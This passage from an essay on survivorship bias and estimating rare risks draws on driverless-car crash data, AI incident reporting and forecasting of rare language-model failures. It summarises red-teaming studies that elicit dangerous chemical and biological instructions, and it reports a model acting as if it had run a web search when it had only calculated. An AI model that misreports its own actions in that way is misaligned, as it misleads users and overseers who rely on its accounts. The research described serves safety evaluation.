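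Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, independently reached a similar result in *Rise of the machines*. They read the descriptions of driverless-car crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. The injury rate was lower partly because nobody was inside the Waymo in almost half of these crashes.

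None of the fleet's crashes in that study was fatal, but this is very weak evidence about deaths. The human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 33% chance of having none.

This human rate is twice the one Kalra and Paddock used, mainly because it counts drivers in fatal crashes, while they counted deaths. The blog Driverless Future objects that counting deaths instead of fatal crashes overstates how often human drivers fail, because one crash can kill several people. But one crash can also involve several drivers. A fleet operator counts each of its cars involved in a crash, so the comparable human figure counts each driver in a fatal crash, as Teoh and colleagues do.

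The number of miles needed also rises with each fatal crash. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes, because many of the larger mileage estimates rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for such small numbers. The table uses exact limits from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

| Fatal crashes in the record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
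|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo's mileage at the end of June was just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Against the higher human rate, it would be enough if there had been one fatal crash, but not if there had been two. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, so its summary does not show how many of the three most serious crashes killed someone. There may also have been more than three, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time.

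Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It points instead to a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it took the place of the driver who started them, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation only covers crashes that humans caused, and a driverless car might kill people in other ways.

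### Old miles and new software

Pooling old and new trips assumes that they carry the same risk. Suppose the delivery company has lost 634 robots in 63,400 direct trips and then installs an update that raises the risk from 1% to 5% per trip. After another 1,000 trips it will have lost about 50 more robots, but the pooled loss rate will have risen only to 1.06%.

Insurers have this problem when they price coverage for driverless cars. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that the population of human drivers changes gradually, whereas each software release can change a whole fleet's risk at once. Waymo's published comparison combines the miles driven under all its releases. The company says splitting the miles by release would make the results less certain, and that it tests each release separately before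 using it.

Some releases may not be in use long enough to establish their own safety record. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, a release running on every car would need 26 days without a serious crash to show that it has fewer than human drivers do. To show the same for fatal crashes, it would need about eight months without one, even using the higher human rate. The count would have to start again after any update that affected the risk.

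Outsiders can't compare crashes across software versions. Jang found only three versions in the public crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, and about 99% of the 648 crashes had the same version label.

Risk also varies between cities. Jang calculated rates from 2.9 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. A rate pooled from the study's other three cities would predict about 345 crashes in Phoenix, which had 134.

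These differences are probably exaggerated. Jang had no mileage figures by city for this period and estimated them from each city's share of Waymo's past driving, although Austin's share was growing. Waymo's totals imply about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone, while Jang estimated 7.3 million for the whole 11 months. Waymo's own rates of injury crashes vary less, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

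For a city where the cars have never driven, Jang's model estimates the crash rate from cities with similar streets and traffic. Its 95% range for Miami is 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, so the existing record is little help in predicting the rate there. The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver are all below 1.2, far lower than the rate in any city in the data. This is apparently because the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version, which for the main version multiplies the crash rate by about six.

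The type of road matters too. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has driven few miles on freeways. In November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company said that no collisions or injuries resulted, so even a complete crash record would not have revealed the problem.

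### Faults that every car shares

Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake, as several did at the construction closure. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Carscoops reported that by the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

Pooling can still reveal a shared fault if the cars meet the conditions that trigger it at different times. Each car that reaches a construction closure is then a separate test, and the company can stop the rest of the fleet after the first few failures. Pooling helps much less if one event, such as a faulty update or a cyberattack, affects every car at once.

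Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for 100 days. Each robot has its own small risk of destruction, and each day there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that would destroy them all. If no robot is lost, the company has 100,000 robot-days without a failure. By the rule of three, the upper bound for each robot's risk from independent causes is 0.003% per day. But the company has observed only 100 days on which the shared event could have happened, so the upper bound for that risk is 3% per day.

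| Type of risk | Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound per day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, for each robot | 100,000 robot-days | 0.003% |
| Shared by the whole fleet | 100 days | 3% |

An analyst who treated every robot-day as an independent test of both risks would put the shared risk below 0.003% as well. Its true value is 0.1%, about 33 times that bound. The company would have a 90% chance of getting through the 100 days without the event, but a 31% chance of losing the whole fleet within a year.

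An independent risk of 0.1% per day would cause the same expected losses but be much easier to detect. The fleet would lose about 95 of its 1,000 robots over the 100 days, the first probably within a few days. The shared risk usually causes no losses over the full 100 days.

To show that the shared risk is below 0.1% per day, the company needs about 3,000 days without the event, or just over eight years, whether it has ten robots or a million.

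Weaker links between agents also reduce what a large fleet can reveal. If the correlation between any two robots' losses on the same day is ρ, then N robots estimate the average risk only as precisely as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent robots would. With 1,000 robots and a correlation of 0.01, this is about 91. However large the fleet, it can never exceed 100.

A company's time in operation limits how low an upper bound it can put on the rate of fleet-wide disasters. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Six years without such a disaster would give an upper bound of one every two years (3/6 = 0.5 a year), even if the company had driven billions of miles. That bound assumes the risk stayed the same, although the software, the cities and the fleet size have all changed.

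The company can learn from a shared disaster only if its records survive. Suppose 1,000 companies each run such a fleet, and the event destroys the company and its records along with its robots. After 100 days, about 905 companies remain, all with clean records. Their combined 90,500 fleet-days without a disaster would put the shared risk below 0.0033% per day. This bound correctly counts days instead of robot-days, but it is still 30 times too low because the records of the other 95 companies are missing.

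A single surviving company is in the same position as the lone robot whose estimate researchers dispute. Even if the company can count its own survival as evidence, that evidence covers only 100 days. To count the missing companies, someone outside the event's reach would need a list of all the fleets that started.

### Reporting duties

A regulator can keep such a list. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. A crash counts if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave a crash out on the grounds that the car handed control to a human just before impact.

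The federal record also keeps crashes from companies that no longer run driverless cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In the federal data, Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, compared with 64 for Waymo.

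But the order does not require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo published enough for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate. The 68% reduction describes a company that is still operating. For the company that stopped, there is a crash count but no rate. Teoh and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to other companies. Treating it as the safety record of driverless cars in general would be survivorship bias, like judging investment funds only by those that survived.

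Crash counts also take a lot of work to interpret. Companies often filed several reports on the same crash, so the 1,692 records in the study covered only 977 incidents. About three quarters of these incidents were crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Nearly all the descriptions had some information blacked out, and a few were blacked out entirely. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents, so a drop in reports after that date doesn't necessarily mean the cars became safer.

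Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month and location, and separately for driverless and supervised driving. This would let researchers calculate rates for every company. To compare software versions, they would also need the mileage of each version.

Reporting duties for other kinds of AI are narrower. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules in force or planned as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but nobody has to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most serious events, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control, and neither requires public disclosure. A developer could therefore report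 a failure to a regulator without it entering any record that other developers can learn from.

Where no one has to report incidents, researchers rely largely on news stories. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They counted two cases in 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. The 2025 entries included only six individual cases, and most of the increase came from broader reports, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A rise in such counts can reflect more reporting, more use or more harm per use, and a low count may mean only that nobody was looking for cases.

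## Near misses, extrapolation and advice from outside the record

Even a complete count of lost robots contains no direct evidence about a disaster that none of them has encountered. To estimate the chance of such a disaster, the delivery company has to use other evidence, such as milder events, the trend in their severity, or records that someone else kept. It can also have its robots ask someone who already knows the danger.

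### Near misses

A near miss is a dangerous event that the agent survives. Suppose a crowd attacks the robot on 2% of trips and one attack in 50 destroys it, so the risk of destruction is 0.04% per trip. In 1,000 trips, the company would expect 20 attacks but have only a 33% chance of losing a robot. If it knows what fraction of attacks destroy a robot, it can roughly estimate the risk of destruction from those 20 attacks. It would need about 50,000 trips to record 20 destructions.

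People don't always treat near misses as warnings. In Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants rated the manager of a fictional space mission about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong. In another experiment, people controlling a simulated Mars rover were more willing to drive through bad weather if they knew the rover had come through it unharmed before.

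Surviving a dangerous event is evidence that such events happen, though it can also be reassuring because it is evidence that they are survivable. Ćirković and colleagues give a formula for a survivor that knows neither the chance of an event nor its lethality, and starts by treating all values of both as equally likely. After k survived events in n trials, the formula implies an average estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for the chance of an event and 1/(k + 2) for its lethality. The table shows the resulting estimates of the risk of destruction per trip after 100 trips, alongside those of two survivors that know more.

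| Attacks survived | Knows that half of attacks are fatal | Knows neither number | Knows that attacks happen on 2% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49% | 0.49% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.98% | 0.65% | 0.67% |
| 2 | 1.47% | 0.74% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 2.94% | 0.84% | 0.29% |

A near miss should make the first two robots more worried and the third less worried. The third already knew how often attacks happen, so it learns only that they are less deadly than it feared. A rover driver with a reliable weather forecast is in a similar position to the third robot. If the driver also knows the chance that a storm will wreck the rover, earlier escapes should not change the driver's estimate of the risk.

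Estimating the risk of disaster from near misses assumes that both have the same causes. Suppose pedestrians knock robots over on 5% of trips along one street and 1% along another, and one fall in 100 destroys the robot. The second street has an open manhole that destroys the robot on another 0.2% of trips. The second street looks five times safer if we count only the falls that robots survive, but its true risk of destruction is 0.21% per trip, about four times the first street's 0.05%.

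Some dangers may produce no near misses. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) discusses catastrophes that become likely only after some quantity has built up to a threshold, like the pressure in a balloon. Before the balloon bursts, there may be no smaller bursts from which to estimate the threshold.

### Extending the trend in severity

If near misses vary in severity, an analyst can estimate how quickly they become rarer as they get worse. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that extends such trends beyond the worst event on record.

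The analyst first chooses a threshold, u, and keeps only the events above it. If the threshold is too low, ordinary events distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few events remain. The next step is to fit a curve to the excesses, the amounts by which events exceed the threshold. For a wide range of distributions, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. The analyst then extends the fitted curve to a more severe level, x:

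chance of exceeding x = (chance of exceeding u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ the shape of the tail. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, in which extreme events are relatively common, and a negative ξ gives a tail with an upper limit. When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), and σ is the average excess.

Suppose 1% of all trips include a collision above 10 joules, and the excesses over 10 joules follow the ξ = 0 curve with an average of 5 joules. The chance that a trip includes a collision above 50 joules is then 0.01 × e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 300,000. A company with a complete record of 100,000 trips could estimate this without having had such a collision.

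Now suppose the company has only the survivors' records, and the chance of surviving a collision of x joules is e^(−(x − 10)/20), which falls from 100% at 10 joules to 37% at 30 and 14% at 50. The recorded excesses still follow an exponential curve, but their average is now 4 joules. The company would estimate the chance of a collision above 50 joules at about 1 in 2.7 million, which is nine times too low. Its estimate for collisions above 30 joules would be only about three times too low, so the error grows as the company extrapolates further. As with the power law described earlier, the curve fits the records well even though the estimates are biased.

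The inverse weighting described earlier corrects this bias, using the survival chance at each severity. A recorded collision at 30 joules counts as 2.7 collisions, and one at 50 joules as 7.4. In a large enough sample, this restores the true average of 5 joules.

The correction depends on accurate survival probabilities. If the company assumed that survival falls half as fast as it really does, its corrected estimate at 50 joules would still be about three times too low. Few robots survive hard collisions, so the result also depends heavily on a handful of records with large weights. If no robots survive above 40 joules, the company has no records to reweight in that range, but it can correct the frequencies below 40 joules and extrapolate from them. As in the earlier example with three grades of accident, the extrapolation depends on the trend continuing above 40 joules.

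The weighting is meant for a group whose destroyed members are missing. If Thomas is right, a single robot that nobody selected for having survived should not apply the weighting to its own record.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers of language models extrapolate from test results because a model may handle a few thousand queries in testing and billions after release. A harmful answer does not destroy the model or erase the test result, so the test records are limited by the rarity of harmful answers but not by survivorship bias.

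In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from each test by measuring how close the model comes to failing. A model might refuse a query almost every time but give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer queries.

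A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest expected p by the same factor. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻³, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If the line stays straight, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a p of 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a p of about 2%.

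Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query would elicit the instructions among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

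Jones and colleagues were more accurate when they estimated how often queries would exceed a level of risk too rare to measure in the test. These estimates were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. All the deployments in the study were simulated, at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and drew their queries from the same source.

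A follow-up by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the method regularly underestimates risk. The study used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the median forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

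Part of the error is noise from the small number of scores, which tends to make forecasts too high. The shape of the tail can make them too high or too low. The most serious problem arises when the test lacks a rare kind of input that deployment contains. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which an agent crosses a grid, and about 0.15% of grids are full of traps. A test of 96 grids has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three on average. The line fitted to ordinary grids cannot be used to predict how badly the agent does on the trap-filled ones.

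They propose training the model so that forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate. They repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test and a large deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models, whose replies to ordinary prompts became mostly asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left nearly all ordinary replies normal. But the training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it doesn't help with kinds of failure that nobody has thought to include.

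OpenAI researchers have tried counting failures directly in a realistic test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

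Direct counting also works poorly when failures are rare. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance of seeing it is about 10%. They suggest importance sampling. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a related method that moves towards severe behaviour in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. Both approaches produce the failures to count them, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. This is a reason to keep working on extrapolation.

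### Records that do not depend on survival

Another approach is to look for evidence that the disaster would not have destroyed or hidden. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids whose orbits come near Earth's and calculate how often they should hit. If there were 1,000 asteroids of a dangerous size and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year, an impact would happen about once in a million years. This calculation doesn't use Earth's history, so it doesn't matter that humans could only have evolved if there had been no recent giant impact.

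Craters on the Moon have a similar advantage, because an impact there would leave life on Earth unharmed. They also erode much more slowly than craters on Earth. But Ćirković and colleagues wrote in 2010 that scientists could not date enough lunar craters precisely, and that most of the large ones came from an unusual period of bombardment about 4 billion years ago. Including that period would make the present risk look too high. Crater counts also give only an average rate, which may differ from today's if the number of asteroids and comets has varied.

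Telescope surveys could have missed a population of large, dark objects. Earth's craters can help test for such a population, although the crater record is subject to survivorship bias. The two records can therefore be useful together.

Astronomers can study galaxies like the Milky Way to estimate the risk from exploding stars, and they can use what they know about the Sun's neighbourhood to estimate the risk of a collision with a passing star or black hole. The risk from supervolcanoes is harder to estimate because the outside evidence that Ćirković and colleagues list is the distribution of geological hot spots that could produce such eruptions, and turning that distribution into a rate requires a model of how often hot spots erupt.

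The delivery company might use police reports of attacks on pedestrians, which someone would file whether or not any robot survived. The reports would help estimate how often the crowd turns violent, but the company would still need crash tests or wreckage to estimate how often violence destroys a robot.

### Asking a mentor

A robot that cannot work out the danger from any record might still learn to avoid it by asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that makes T decisions in a row and cannot recover from a catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise its chance of surviving all T steps, which is the product of each step's probability of avoiding catastrophe given that none has happened yet. If that probability were 99.9% at every step, the agent would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

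At any step the agent can query a mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. Plaut and colleagues want the agent's overall chance of survival to approach the mentor's as T grows, and the share of steps on which it queries the mentor to approach zero, so that the agent eventually acts mostly on its own.

The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions. This protects it from the survivorship bias of the learners described earlier. Surviving a trip has no effect on what it does next, so a long run of safe trips does not lead it to take more risks.

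To learn from a limited number of queries, the agent has to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If the mentor took some action in situation x′, then taking that action in situation x changes the chance of survival, compared with the mentor's own choice in x, by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Advice about one crowd is therefore nearly as good for a very similar crowd.

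This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor shrinks toward zero as T grows, there are always environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help in the next.

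For example, suppose L is 1 and the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 equal sections. A wrong action lowers the chance of survival by only 0.0025 percentage points on average. But if the agent makes a million decisions and queries 1,000 times, it will never query in at least 9,000 of the sections. If it guesses in those sections, it will be wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of survival will be roughly 1 in 77,000.

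The positive result adds the condition that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues require the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension, two standard measures of how flexibly a class of rules can fit arbitrary patterns of actions. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also not be too concentrated in any small region. The rule "take the safe route if the crowd is denser than some level" belongs to a class with a VC dimension of 1, while the rules in the impossibility proof have no finite limit on their complexity.

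The algorithm keeps a weighted list of possible rules and updates the weights after observing what the mentor does. Before taking an action, it checks whether the mentor has ever taken that action in a similar enough situation, and queries the mentor if not. Learning the rule keeps mistakes rare, and querying in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each mistake can do. Under these conditions, the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of survival goes to zero, as does the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor.

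The gap and the share of steps that need queries may shrink very slowly. The bounds depend on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over T steps the gap shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Over a million steps, these formulas give a gap of 0.01 and queries on 10% of steps with one dimension, but a gap of 0.52 and queries on 72% of steps with ten. Bounds that weak would offer little reassurance about a robot that navigates city streets.

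The first paper concerns only survival, but a delivery robot also has to deliver parcels. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that collect rewards and whose actions can permanently change what they can do later. It gives the example of an agent choosing between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without other information, the agent cannot tell which is which, and it cannot switch after trying one.

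Under similar assumptions, an agent with a mentor can provably bring its average reward per step close to the mentor's while the share of steps on which it queries the mentor goes to zero. The agent needs no resets or prior knowledge of its environment, even if the number of possible situations is infinite.

Local generalisation still has to hold. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the agent could not judge similarity by size alone and would need a measure that treated the two spots as different. The agent must be able to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, though it doesn't need a full description of it. A robot would fail to avoid the open manhole if its sensors could not distinguish that street from one where the mentor had already helped.

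These guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor will be reckless too. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

The mentor may also have learned from a biased record. Suppose the mentor is an older robot that has survived 300 trips on a direct route with a 1% risk per trip. It has concluded that the route is safe and recommends it every time. A new robot that learns to copy it perfectly will meet the theorem's standard and will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. Asking ten such survivors would not help if they had all learned from the same kind of record. The owner would be a better mentor because the owner knows how many robots set out and how many came back.
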